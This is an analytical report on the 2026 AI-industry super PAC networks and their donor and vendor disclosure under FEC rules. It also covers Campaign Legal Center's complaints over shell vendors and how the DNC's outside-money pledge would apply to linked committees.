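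Public First Action is a harder case, because outsiders can't know what its donors asked for. If a donor gives the nonprofit $1 million for its general work, and its leaders later decide to send $1 million to Jobs and Democracy, the nonprofit is the true donor. But if the donor gave the money on condition that it went to Jobs and Democracy under the nonprofit's name, the transfer would look much more like a straw donation. No such condition has come to light. Anthropic, the only donor whose terms are public, ruled out using its gifts to influence elections. Public First Action could have made all its transfers without Anthropic's money, since it had raised about $60 million from others by the end of June.

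The nonprofit must also keep election work from becoming its main activity. Its transfers to super PACs equal about 30% of the $80 million it had announced by June, which suggests that it could do more election work without breaking this rule. This estimate is rough because the tax rules are based on how a group uses its money, and Public First Action's total spending isn't public.

The main legal complaint about either network's finances concerns how American Mission and Think Big paid their vendors, not transfers between committees. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the complaint, which was made to the FEC.

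### Convenience or concealment?

Dividing a network this way has practical benefits. Separate party arms can run ads that would look odd coming from the same sponsor. A state committee can follow one state's registration and reporting rules without making the whole network follow them. A central committee also lets donors give once and leave the split between parties and races for later. Leading the Future seems to have worked this way, sending round sums to both arms as the campaign went on and keeping a large reserve in the central committee.

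Citation Needed, however, writes that layering money through Leading the Future's committees and its nonprofit "obscures the original source of the funds". For the super PACs, this is true only in a weak sense. A reader who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future, and one more search turns up the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz. Most voters won't make either search, so the extra step does make the donors less visible, but it doesn't remove any information from the record.

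The charge is stronger when a nonprofit supplies the money. When Public First Action's known payments to super PACs totaled $5.5 million, Transformer called it a "dark money" vehicle and found it ironic that a group demanding openness from AI companies kept its own donors anonymous. Those payments have since more than quadrupled. About three quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy raised can be traced only as far as the nonprofit.

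For money that ended up in a super PAC anyway, the clearest difference between giving through a nonprofit and giving to a political committee is that the nonprofit route hides the donor. Party branding and bookkeeping don't explain the choice. The network already had a central committee with named donors, Public First PAC, and other donors could have given to it as individuals did when they contributed $3.9 million. Some may have worried about their jobs or business relationships. Some may have wanted a single gift to pay for lobbying and public campaigns as well as elections, which a nonprofit can combine more easily.

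The nonprofit Build American AI also does not disclose its donors, but it does not appear to have paid for Think Big's ads. The only large donors in Think Big's reports are Leading the Future and Ron Conway.

### The Fairshake precedent

Leading the Future took this design from the crypto network Fairshake, whose lead super PAC passes some of its money to a Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, and a Democratic arm, Protect Progress. Sledge describes the model as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who want unwelcome rules and reward allies in both parties. The consumer group Public Citizen calls such committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs.

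The AI networks don't copy Fairshake exactly, because Fairshake's lead committee also buys ads itself. It had spent $12.9 million on them by September 2026, according to White. Public First PAC had bought none by early December, and Leading the Future had bought none by June, the latest date for which Transformer gives a figure. An ad from Fairshake can therefore carry the name of the committee that reports the large donations. In the AI networks, an ad about a candidate nearly always comes from a committee at least one transfer away from the large donations.

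The crypto and AI networks now often spend on the same races. White counted 23 races that had drawn spending from both industries' PACs, totaling more than $71.8 million. The most common pairing was Defend American Jobs and American Mission, the networks' Republican arms.

Fairshake's example may matter most for unspent money. Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI PACs* found that the 32 committees it tracks began the 2026 cycle with $70.5 million left over from the previous one. The two AI networks didn't exist yet, so this was presumably crypto money. When Koltai counted, Leading the Future had raised about $75.5 million and paid out about $52 million, which left it with more than $23 million. It can likewise keep whatever it didn't spend in the last days of the midterms for the 2028 presidential primaries.

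## Can a voter or a rival campaign tell who paid for an ad?

A voter can usually find out which organisation bought an election ad, often from the ad itself. It takes longer to learn who funded that organisation, because super PACs name their donors only in periodic reports. It can be impossible to trace the money back to the person or company that first provided it.

Think Big is the sponsor of its ads, and its main funder is Leading the Future. The money originally comes mostly from Greg and Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's two founders.

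### What each public record shows

The "paid for by" notice identifies the sponsor. Under federal regulations, an ad that no candidate authorised must say so and give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or website. The payer doesn't have to list its donors in the notice or say what kind of organisation it is.

That second omission matters to a rival campaign because the DNC's test depends on whether the sponsor is a super PAC or a 501(c)(4), and the campaign can't tell that from names such as "Think Big" and "American Mission". It can easily identify a super PAC, because super PACs register with the FEC. American Mission did so on 20 August 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed with the FEC against both party arms. A sponsor missing from the register could be a nonprofit, a trade association or an LLC, so the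 campaign would have to investigate further. The campaign would not need to know the sponsor's donors to report the ad.

The FEC's *48-hour reports* says a PAC must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000 for a given election. The rule also applies in non-election years, so it would cover independent expenditures on ads about presidential candidates in 2027. After the 20th day before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. The 24-hour rule stops applying 24 hours before election day, so an ad that first runs in the last few hours may appear only in the committee's next regular report.

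The thresholds apply to each race, and a committee must add its spending on ads for one candidate to its spending on ads against an opponent, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. A super PAC that spends $6,000 praising one Senate candidate and $5,000 attacking another in the same primary must file.

These reports list the vendor, the amount, the date, the type of ad and the candidate the sponsor supported or opposed. A rival campaign could use that last entry as evidence in a complaint to the DNC. The reports don't list donors. A committee must also include the same ads in its next regular report, so adding the two reports together counts the spending twice.

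A super PAC's donors appear only in its regular reports. If a donor is another super PAC, a reader also has to check that committee's reports.

| Public record | What it reveals | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Paid for by" notice | The sponsor | With the ad |
| 48-hour or 24-hour report | The sponsor, the vendor, the cost and the candidate | Within two days, or one day close to the vote |
| Sponsor's regular report | The sponsor's donors | Monthly, quarterly or twice a year |
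| Regular report of a super PAC that funded the sponsor | That super PAC's donors | Monthly, quarterly or twice a year |
| FEC report of a 501(c)(4) that funded the sponsor | Usually none exists | Never |

A nonprofit that makes independent expenditures itself must also file quick spending reports on a separate form, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. Issue ads are exempt from this requirement if they don't urge people to vote for or against a candidate.

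Sometimes even the sponsor is hard to identify. *The Influence Machine*, an article on Substack, describes how Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, paid lifestyle influencers for posts promoting its views. The posts looked like personal opinions and didn't indicate who had paid for them. None of the records above would have helped a follower who didn't suspect an ad.

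### Could donors stay hidden until after the first debates?

A super PAC that reports twice a year could keep its new donors' names private through both the June and July debates in 2027.

A PAC that doesn't file monthly files only two regular reports in a non-election year. The FEC's *Year-End Report notice for PACs and parties (2026)* sets the deadline for the first at 31 July 2027, covering money received up to 30 June. The deadline is a Saturday, but the FEC doesn't extend deadlines that fall on weekends, and committees that file electronically have until 11:59 p.m. The DNC won't announce exact debate dates until January, but any date in July falls on or before that deadline. Unless the committee files early, viewers of both debates could have seen months of its ads without knowing who funded them.

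The gap in the second half of the year is just as long. A donation made on 1 July 2027 would not have to be disclosed until 31 January 2028, about seven months later, and the party plans three more debates in that half of the year.

| When a super PAC receives the money | Deadline if it files twice a year | Deadline if it files monthly |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 31 July 2027 | 20 February 2027 |
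| May 2027 | 31 July 2027 | 20 June 2027 |
| June 2027 | 31 July 2027 | 20 July 2027 |
| July 2027 | 31 January 2028 | 20 August 2027 |
| December 2027 | 31 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |

A committee may change its filing schedule once per calendar year if it notifies the FEC in writing. One that filed monthly during the midterms could switch to the slower schedule for 2027, but it couldn't switch back and forth to suit each debate.

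A pop-up committee would particularly benefit from these dates. This is a super PAC formed shortly before an election, often so that its donors become public only after the vote. The FEC requires a new committee's first report to include everything it did before registering, so its donors' names would eventually come out, but too late for the early debates.

The disclosure calendar matters less for money that Leading the Future has already raised. If it spends its leftover midterm money on presidential ads in spring 2027, the main donors are already on record. A gift from a new donor in January 2027 would take longer to become public.

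Moore writes that people often call super PACs "gray money" groups because they disclose the original sources of their funds only patchily. He adds that when contributions pass through several groups, voters may not learn of the trail until after they vote. Such transfers can delay disclosure if the groups report on different schedules. Leading the Future sent American Mission $5 million on 24 February 2026. American Mission was filing monthly that spring, so its report due on 20 March should have included the payment. But Leading the Future seems to have filed quarterly, since Axios reported its first-quarter figures on 16 April. For almost four weeks, a reader could see the transfer but not the $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given Leading the Future in February.

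### Whose money paid for a $100,000 ad?

Even complete reports don't show which donor paid for a particular ad. Suppose Think Big bought a $100,000 ad in late April 2026. By then, Think Big had received $10 million from Leading the Future, according to Campaign Legal Center, and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, according to NOTUS. If the two shared the cost in proportion to what they gave, Leading the Future would have paid about $95,200 and Conway about $4,800.

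The next step is to divide Leading the Future's share among its own donors. Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. The Brockmans' $25 million is about a fifth of the $125.1 million total, so their share of the ad would be about $19,000.

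But that figure is too low because the complaint counts Andreessen Horowitz's money twice, once for the firm and once for its founders. Leading the Future actually received about $75.1 million from donors.

Its bank balance confirms this. The committee had paid out roughly $44 million by the end of June. If it had raised $125 million, it would have had about $81 million left, but Axios found it had only $31.5 million. The smaller total also fits an earlier version of Citation Needed's tracker, which counted $75.8 million for the network, including the outside gifts to its party arms.

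With the right total, the calculation is:

$100,000 × (10 ÷ 10.5) × (25 ÷ 75.1) ≈ $31,700

This treats everything Leading the Future received as one pool, regardless of when it arrived. Its first $5 million transfer to Think Big went out in December 2025, so Andreessen Horowitz's February 2026 gift can't have funded any of it.

Accountants often handle this kind of problem with a "first in, first out" rule, which assumes that the oldest money leaves first. Leading the Future raised about $50.1 million from donors in 2025, half of it from the Brockmans, and had not spent that much by the end of June 2026. Under this rule, all the money it had sent Think Big by April came from 2025 gifts, and the Brockmans' share of the ad rises to about $47,500.

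That answer still treats the money inside Think Big as a single pool. If first in, first out applies there too, Conway's share may be zero. Think Big had received $5.5 million by the end of 2025, including Conway's gift, and had spent $6.7 million by the time of the complaint. An ad bought after the first $5.5 million was spent would be paid for entirely by Leading the Future's February transfer, and the Brockmans' share would be about $49,900.

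Another reasonable method is to treat each transfer as a mix of all the money in Leading the Future's account that day. The Brockmans then supplied about half of the December payment. They also supplied about 30% of the 24 February transfer, if Andreessen Horowitz's new gift had arrived by then. Averaging the two shares attributes about $38,000 of the ad's cost to the Brockmans.

| Method | The Brockmans' share of the $100,000 ad |
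|---|---|
| Pool the complaint's $125.1 million | $19,000 (counts some gifts twice) |
| Pool the corrected $75.1 million | $31,700 |
| Pool the balance at each transfer | About $38,000 |
| First in, first out at Leading the Future only | $47,500 |
| First in, first out at both committees | $49,900 |
| Assign each donor's money freely | Anything from $0 to $100,000 |

The bank records don't rule out the last row, though it may look strange. The Brockmans could have paid for none of the ad, since Conway's $500,000 was enough to buy it, or for all of it, since their $25 million was enough to cover both transfers to Think Big.

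Only the $19,000 figure is a factual mistake. The others come from different conventions for attributing pooled money, and no filing could show which is right because there is no single correct way to do it. It is safer to describe the donors' shares of the pool than their shares of an ad. Leading the Future had supplied about 95% of Think Big's money, and the Brockmans had given about a third of the money donors had given Leading the Future.

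### When the money passes through a nonprofit

The same exercise for the rival network soon runs into a dead end. By 30 September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million, including $15.4 million from Public First Action and about $4 million from Public First PAC. If it bought a $100,000 ad and all its funders shared the cost proportionally, about $74,000 would come directly from Public First Action, the nonprofit. Another $19,500 would come from Public First PAC, whose own money came partly from the nonprofit and partly from people it names. Splitting that share as well leaves the following:

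| Where the public trail ends | Share of the $100,000 ad |
|---|---|
| Public First Action, donors unnamed in FEC reports | About $78,000 |
| Named donors to Public First PAC | About $15,500 |
| Other receipts of Jobs and Democracy | About $6,500 |

A reader can list nearly everyone whose money might have paid for a Think Big ad, but can't tell how much each of them contributed. The reader can't complete such a list for Jobs and Democracy. Neither better accounting conventions nor waiting for the next report can fix this.

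The comparison applies to candidate ads from the two Democratic arms. If Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, ran an issue ad, voters and rival campaigns could trace the money only as far as the nonprofit in that case too.

### What Anthropic's restriction can guarantee

Anthropic gave Public First Action two gifts of $20 million and barred it from using either in elections. When it announced the second gift in July 2026, Anthropic applied the ban to state and local races as well as federal ones.

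Anthropic hadn't mentioned such a limit when it announced the first gift in February. It said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but many news organisations assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer made the restriction public in April, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, after asking whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. At the time, Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned only federal elections. Either that was shorthand, or the company later broadened the terms.

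Under this restriction, Public First Action may not pass Anthropic's $40 million to a super PAC or spend it on an ad urging people to vote for someone. If the group ran out of other money, it would have to stop its election work, even if it still had millions of dollars from Anthropic.

The nonprofit had not reached that point. Based on the total Axios reported in June, other donors had given it well over twice what it is known to have sent to super PACs. It could therefore have easily kept its promise to Anthropic, provided those donors had left enough of their money unrestricted.

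But a restriction can't stop a gift from freeing up other funds. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to spend $7 million on public education and $3 million on elections. A company gives it another $3 million for education only. The nonprofit spends the company's money on education and moves $3 million of its other money to elections. It has obeyed the restriction and still spends $7 million on education, but its election spending has doubled to $6 million.

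The tax rules strengthen this effect, because a gift that pays only for education can raise the amount a nonprofit can legally spend on elections. Transformer explains that people usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s political activity as less than half of its spending. On that reading, the nonprofit in this example couldn't have spent $6 million of its original $10 million on elections, but it could once it had $13 million to spend.

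Whether Anthropic's gift affected Public First Action's election spending depends on what the group would have done without it. If the group would have run a much smaller education campaign and spent the same on elections, the gift had no effect on election spending. Outsiders can't check because the group doesn't publish its budget or its other donors' terms. Transformer asked in April how much of the group's money could go to elections, and a spokesman didn't answer that question.

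It can also be hard to tell an educational ad from an election ad. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so, as Transformer points out, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes. Many viewers would still take it as a reason to vote for him. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's money paid for the ad, but whether an ad like this counts as "influence" depends on how Anthropic and the group define the word.

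Transformer suggests that the early misunderstanding may have helped the group, because politicians who believed Anthropic would fund election ads had more reason to think that supporting regulation was safe. Jobs and Democracy alone went on to spend $18.5 million on ads, so the article's warning that the network might prove a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections now looks wrong.

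Anthropic's own donations therefore did not pay for the network's candidate ads. Anthropic employees helped pay for them with personal money, as OpenAI's president did for the rival network's ads.

### What the ads talked about

Viewers who didn't recognise the AI networks as sponsors would have had trouble guessing their interests from an ad's subject. Koltai's study of online video ads found that the two networks often didn't mention AI at all. She contrasts this with polls showing distrust of AI among voters of both parties, which gives both networks an obvious reason to talk about something else.

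A typical ad, described in a June 2026 news story carried by ArcaMax, praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for standing up to "big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. The story called the super PACs' names "nondescript" and the ad's text generic.

Neither network had to mention AI in its ads. A super PAC that wants a candidate to win will choose the message most likely to work, as candidates do in their own ads. A voter could therefore watch the ad, read the notice at the end and still not know that the sponsor cared about AI.

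A viewer could learn the sponsor's purpose from its website, but not from the ad itself. Think Big states on its site, which Campaign Legal Center attached to its complaint, that it backs Democrats with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision".

### New York's 12th district

The Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, drew by far the most AI money of any race. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, one of many candidates, or about 42% of their spending on all the primaries.

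Most of this money was spent late in the race. Axios reported in mid-April that Jobs and Democracy had spent nearly $470,000 supporting Bores. Think Big had spent just over $2.4 million attacking him by early May, according to Campaign Legal Center. The two sides must therefore have spent well over $15 million in the last two months before the 23 June vote.

Think Big opposed Bores because of his work on AI regulation, but it didn't tell voters that. *The Influence Machine* found that $4.4 million of its ads against him were about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and Palantir, a data company where he used to work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, controls a company that gave $250,000 to American Mission, Think Big's Republican counterpart. That money didn't go to Think Big, so it would be wrong to say that Lonsdale funded the attack. Still, a voter who disliked Palantir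 might have wanted to know that one of its co-founders was a donor to Think Big's network.

Bores's campaign had no trouble identifying its opponents. In January he told NOTUS that they were "people who want unbridled control over the American workforce". The press covered the race heavily, and the main donors to Leading the Future were publicly known well before the vote. A voter who followed the news could have traced Think Big's ads to the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. Voters in the networks' many lower-profile races were less likely to get that help from reporters.

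Bores lost, but he had several rivals, so his defeat is weak evidence that the ads worked. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, while one had lost and two had yet to face voters. That record is also weak evidence, since a group can pick candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge suggests that the race led the AI groups to become less visible, and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

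The ads supporting Bores were harder to trace before the vote. Public First PAC reported quarterly, so the $2.4 million that five AI company employees gave it in the second week of June became public only in mid-July, about three weeks after the vote. Some committees have to file an extra report just before a primary, but it covers money only up to the 20th day before the vote, which was 3 June. A voter in Manhattan could have learned within a day or two that Jobs and Democracy had bought another ad for Bores, but not that these five people had just given money to the network behind it.

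## Why did two AI super PACs pay nearly all their ad money to new Delaware companies?

Neither super PAC appears to have publicly explained the payments. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleges that Think Big and American Mission used the companies to hide which firms worked on their ads. It filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026, and seven months later the agency still didn't have enough commissioners to open an investigation.

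The complaint is about who received the super PACs' money, so a full list of their ad-makers and pollsters wouldn't reveal any new donors.

### The two companies

When Campaign Legal Center (2026) wrote its complaint, Think Big had spent $6,715,802, 96.8% of it with Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4,366,188, nearly all of it with Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

The complaint gives two totals for Summit Ridge and lists both as 94.4% of American Mission's spending. That percentage is correct only for the smaller total, $4,123,003, which covers ads alone. The larger total, $4,152,882, includes another $29,879 for website services, bank fees and other overheads, and is 95.1% of American Mission's spending. The table uses the larger total because the figure for Lantern also includes overheads.

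| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Registered with the FEC | 15 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Company it paid | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Company registered in Delaware | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Company's address | Mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada |
| Amount paid to the company | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
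| Share of the super PAC's spending | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Company's other known clients | None | American Mission Florida |

Each company received all the money its super PAC spent on independent expenditures. Lantern also received payment for research, consulting and about $600,000 of polling. Campaign Legal Center argues that a single vendor rarely offers so many specialised services, least of all one that is a few weeks old and has no website.

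Many of the payments listed in the complaint's appendices are also round sums plus $25, an oddity Campaign Legal Center doesn't mention. Think Big paid Lantern $20,025 for strategy consulting in January, February and March, and American Mission made payments of $354,025 and $511,025 to Summit Ridge. Think Big also once paid Lantern $25 as a "payment processing fee". This would make sense if the companies were forwarding other firms' bills and adding a bank charge, although an ordinary agency might add the same charge to its own bills.

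Sledge reported that the two companies had received more than $30 million by October 2026. That is consistent with the two party arms' ad spending, which had reached about $35 million by early December.

### The legal argument

Campaign Legal Center's argument has four steps:

1. A committee must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment.
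2. If the committee hires an independent vendor, it can report that vendor and leave out the vendor's subcontractors.
3. If the vendor isn't independent, or only passes the money on, the committee must also report the firms that did the work.
4. Lantern and Summit Ridge don't appear to be independent vendors, so Think Big and American Mission should have reported the firms behind them.

The first step is a plain reading of the statute. The second comes from a 1983 FEC advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, which didn't want to list everyone its media vendor paid. The FEC agreed that it didn't have to, since the vendor was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, didn't have to devote its "full efforts" to Mondale, and expected to have other clients.

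The third step rests on later cases in which the FEC refused to extend that permission. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid other firms through a company that a campaign official had started and that worked out of the campaign's headquarters. Woody Jenkins, who ran for the Senate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank firm through his media vendor because the firm had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator who was supporting her. All three cases ended in settlements.

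Campaign Legal Center concludes that people in Leading the Future's network almost certainly helped create the two companies, but the evidence is circumstantial. The companies appeared on the same day, shortly before the super PACs began buying ads, and seem to work only for committees that Leading the Future funds. Campaign Legal Center hasn't identified an owner, officer or employee of either company.

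At this stage the FEC decides only whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, so the complainant doesn't have to prove its case yet. If the FEC finds reason to believe so, it investigates.

### How the super PACs could defend themselves

The FEC keeps enforcement cases confidential until they close, so any reply from the super PACs would not be public. They could base a reasonable defence on the FEC's past decisions.

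Leaving out subcontractors is normal and usually legal. A vendor may also be new, have one client and use a mailbox. American Mission's own address in the complaint includes a private mailbox number, so Summit Ridge's address proves little. In the Mondale opinion, the question was whether the vendor *had* to work only for the campaign, and a company can have a single client without being required to work only for that client.

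The earlier cases also had better evidence. Stockman's and Bachmann's vendors were each run by someone with a position in the campaign, and Jenkins admitted his motive. No comparable evidence has emerged about Lantern or Summit Ridge.

The super PACs could also cite a more recent case. In 2022 three FEC commissioners wrote that they had voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC because a committee must report a subcontractor only if the first recipient is "merely a conduit" for the money. They added that the rules were uncertain and that Campaign Legal Center had asked the FEC to expand them in 2021. Campaign Legal Center says the commissioners misread both the law and its request, which it says concerned situations the existing rule doesn't cover. Its lawsuit over the dismissal was still on appeal when it filed the AI complaint.

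Even the commissioners' narrower test might not protect the AI super PACs. Think Big probably had to name the pollsters and ad-makers if it hired them itself and Lantern only forwarded the payments. Lantern was more than a conduit if it chose those firms and managed their work. Contracts and invoices would show which is true, but obtaining them would require an investigation. The public evidence seems strong enough to justify an investigation, though not to establish that either super PAC broke the law.

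### Why hide a vendor?

Campaign Legal Center guesses at two reasons in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Vendors may not want to be publicly linked to groups that oppose AI regulation. They may also worry about being tied to a bipartisan network, since politicians press them to work for only one party. For example, a Democratic ad-maker named in Think Big's reports would share a funder with the people who made American Mission's "MAGA warrior" ad.

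A more ordinary explanation is that paying one company is simpler than paying twenty, and a company that only handles bills wouldn't need a website. But such a company would be hard to call an independent vendor, so this explanation would help Campaign Legal Center's case.

### What a vendor's name can reveal

Vendor names can help outsiders detect illegal coordination. Suppose a candidate and a super PAC supporting them use the same media buyer. The buyer knows which weeks the campaign can't afford to be on television, and could schedule the super PAC's ads to fill those weeks. FEC rules treat a shared vendor as one possible channel for coordination. A rival campaign can spot the overlap by comparing the candidate's spending reports with the super PAC's, but only if both name the real buyer. There is no public evidence that the AI super PACs coordinated with anyone through a vendor, but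 outsiders can't use their spending reports to check.

A vendor can also be a clue to who is behind a group. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, an unknown group called the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million of television ads supporting Haley Stevens, AIPAC's preferred candidate. The Intercept reported that people online soon noticed the group had bought the ads through a consulting firm that an AIPAC-affiliated super PAC also used. This raised suspicions about AIPAC but didn't prove it was involved, since consultants often have several clients.

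Hiding a vendor wouldn't help a super PAC avoid the DNC's pledge, because Think Big is still an ad's sponsor when it pays through Lantern. (An LLC that sponsors an ad itself is treated differently.)

### Lead Left PAC

On 14 May 2026, nine days after the AI complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a similar one against Lead Left PAC, a pop-up committee that had registered on 24 April. Lead Left had already spent $2,450,959 on ads in Democratic primaries for House seats in Pennsylvania, Nebraska and Texas. All of it went to two companies that were weeks old, Piruzi LLC and OTG Media LLC.

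The evidence that the committee and its vendor weren't independent is stronger here than in the AI case. Lead Left's treasurer, Tammie Cannon, had incorporated Piruzi, and the company and the committee shared a mailbox at a Staples store in Tallahassee. A spending report Lead Left filed on 13 May includes an entry of $42,667 to Piruzi for "printing / postage" in the Texas race. If another firm did the printing, voters couldn't learn its name from that report.

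Lead Left also timed its filings so that its donors stayed secret until after the votes. Nebraska voted on 12 May, before any report on its donors was due. In Pennsylvania, the period covered by the pre-primary report ended before Lead Left started spending. In Texas, the committee bought ads on 5 May, one day before the period for the pre-runoff report ended, so as a quarterly filer it would have had to submit that report. On 13 May it switched to monthly filing, which exempted it. Campaign Legal Center concedes that this may have been legal.

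As a result, Lead Left didn't have to name its donors until 20 June, after the Texas runoff on 26 May, according to Popular Information's *A GOP dirty tricks operation, exposed*. The article linked the committee to a Republican operative, Caleb Crosby. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* reported that the money came from Conservative Americans PAC, which was funded this cycle by a nonprofit, the American Prosperity Alliance. The apparent aim was to help Democrats whom Republicans expected to beat in November.

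Before those filings, a known media buyer might have revealed Lead Left's party allegiance, because most buyers work for only one party. Campaign Legal Center suggests this is why the committee hid its vendors. This motive applies less to the AI super PACs, whose websites state their position on AI.

Campaign Legal Center filed a third such complaint against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. His campaign reported paying more than 99% of its 2026 spending to "Texas Strategy Group", which doesn't seem to appear in any state's corporate records. The practice is therefore not limited to AI groups or super PACs.

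None of the three complaints concerns the Public First network. That doesn't seem to be out of sympathy for the network's side of the AI debate, since Campaign Legal Center criticised political money from both Anthropic and OpenAI's president in its September study.

### Can the FEC act on the complaints?

At the start of December 2026, the FEC couldn't open an investigation or penalise anyone, because that takes four commissioners and only two of its six seats were filled, both by Democrats. It had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, about a year before Campaign Legal Center filed its complaints over the AI super PACs and Lead Left. Around the time of the Lead Left complaint, NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties* warned that action could take months or even years.

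The Federal Election Commission (FEC) may soon regain its quorum. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected it to confirm them. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026), a statement the reform group Issue One released before the vote, already described the quorum as restored.

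Any investigation needs four votes, so a commission of four would have to agree unanimously. Stow and Woodson don't have to follow the three commissioners who favoured the narrower test in 2022, but if either of them shares that view, the AI complaint could fail.

The commission would also start with more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters. About a third are close to the five-year time limit for civil penalties, so they may well come first. The AI complaint is less urgent by that measure, because the FEC has until December 2030 to seek penalties for the earliest payments listed, which date from December 2025. The agency has also lost many experienced staff.

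The FEC resolved past cases slowly even when it had a quorum. It settled with Jenkins in 2002, more than five years after his Senate race, and with Bachmann in 2017, more than five years after she ran for president. At that pace, the FEC wouldn't resolve the AI complaint until well after the 2028 primaries.

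## How would the pledge apply to a network of linked committees?

Under the published terms, the DNC would look at which organisation bought an ad, not at where that organisation got its money. The pledge can cover an ad only if the sponsor is a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. A transfer between two committees before the ad runs doesn't change whether the pledge applies, unless the money ends up with a sponsor of a different legal type.

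The DNC hasn't ruled on any complaint, so we have to predict from the pledge's wording how it would apply to particular cases. That wording may not change much. According to *When the Rules Meet Reality*, an essay by a lawyer (Hornedo, 2026), Kentucky governor Andy Beshear has asked the party to relax the pledge's limits on raising money with state parties, but an unnamed DNC official told Politico that the rules are final. If they are, the DNC will have to settle the open questions about outside ads one complaint at a time.

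### When one super PAC pays another

Suppose Leading the Future sends Think Big $5 million in May 2027, and Think Big spends it on television ads supporting a Democratic senator for president. If a rival campaign reports the ads, the senator must denounce Think Big, but nobody has to denounce Leading the Future, because it bought no ads.

The result is the same in the other network, even though Leading the Future's donors are on the public record and most of Public First Action's aren't. If Jobs and Democracy PAC bought the ads with money from Public First Action, the senator would have to denounce Jobs and Democracy, not the nonprofit.

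Advertising is the only outside activity on the DNC's list, so the pledge probably doesn't cover a committee that only raises money. A rival campaign that wants the funder named might still point out that the DNC lets campaigns report "raising or spending" that they believe violates the pledge, but "raising" probably refers to the separate ban on joint fundraising with party committees.

The campaign could also argue that a transfer set aside for a television ad is itself spending on television. That argument would be more convincing if Leading the Future had chosen the script and paid for that one ad. But then the "paid for by" notice might well name the wrong sponsor, and the DNC would have to decide whether to look beyond the notice to identify the real one. The DNC has not published any explanation of how it would do that.

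### Several sponsors in one network

A candidate has to denounce a "specific organization" only once. The DNC doesn't define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning is a single legal entity. On that reading, Leading the Future and Think Big are two organizations, because they register with the FEC separately and file their own reports.

Suppose eight candidates are running for president and Leading the Future's network attacks one of them. The other seven each have to make at least one statement, but the number depends on how the network buys its ads and how the DNC counts.

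| How the network buys its attack ads | Statements if each group counts separately | Statements if the network counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| All through Think Big | 7 | 7 |
| Through Think Big, Leading the Future, Building the Future and Build American AI | 28 | 7 |

Treating the network as one organisation would require fewer statements from candidates than counting each group separately, although it sounds stricter. Voters might also learn more if the statement named the whole network, because separate statements would each name a group that few voters have heard of.

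A network that wanted to spare its preferred candidate repeated denunciations could buy everything through one committee and prompt the denunciation early. For example, Think Big could mail a few thousand leaflets for a candidate in spring 2027. Any campaign that has signed the pledge could report them, and nothing in the published terms stops the candidate's own campaign from doing so. The candidate would then denounce Think Big while few voters were paying attention. Think Big could later spend $20 million on television without the candidate having to denounce it again.

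The network would lose that advantage if it moved its advertising to a new super PAC, unless the DNC had decided the two were one organisation.

The DNC can classify a single sponsor without transfer records, but it would probably need them to decide whether two committees count as one. By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had supplied about 98% of Think Big's money. Public First Action and Public First PAC had together supplied about 94% of what Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September. If funding were the test, each network would look like a single organisation.

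Control might be a better test, since a group can depend on one donor and still make its own decisions. Public First Action says its super PACs are independent of it, and a rival campaign would have trouble disproving that from FEC reports. Federal law already treats ordinary PACs under common control as one committee when it applies contribution limits. The DNC could borrow that approach, but hasn't said it will.

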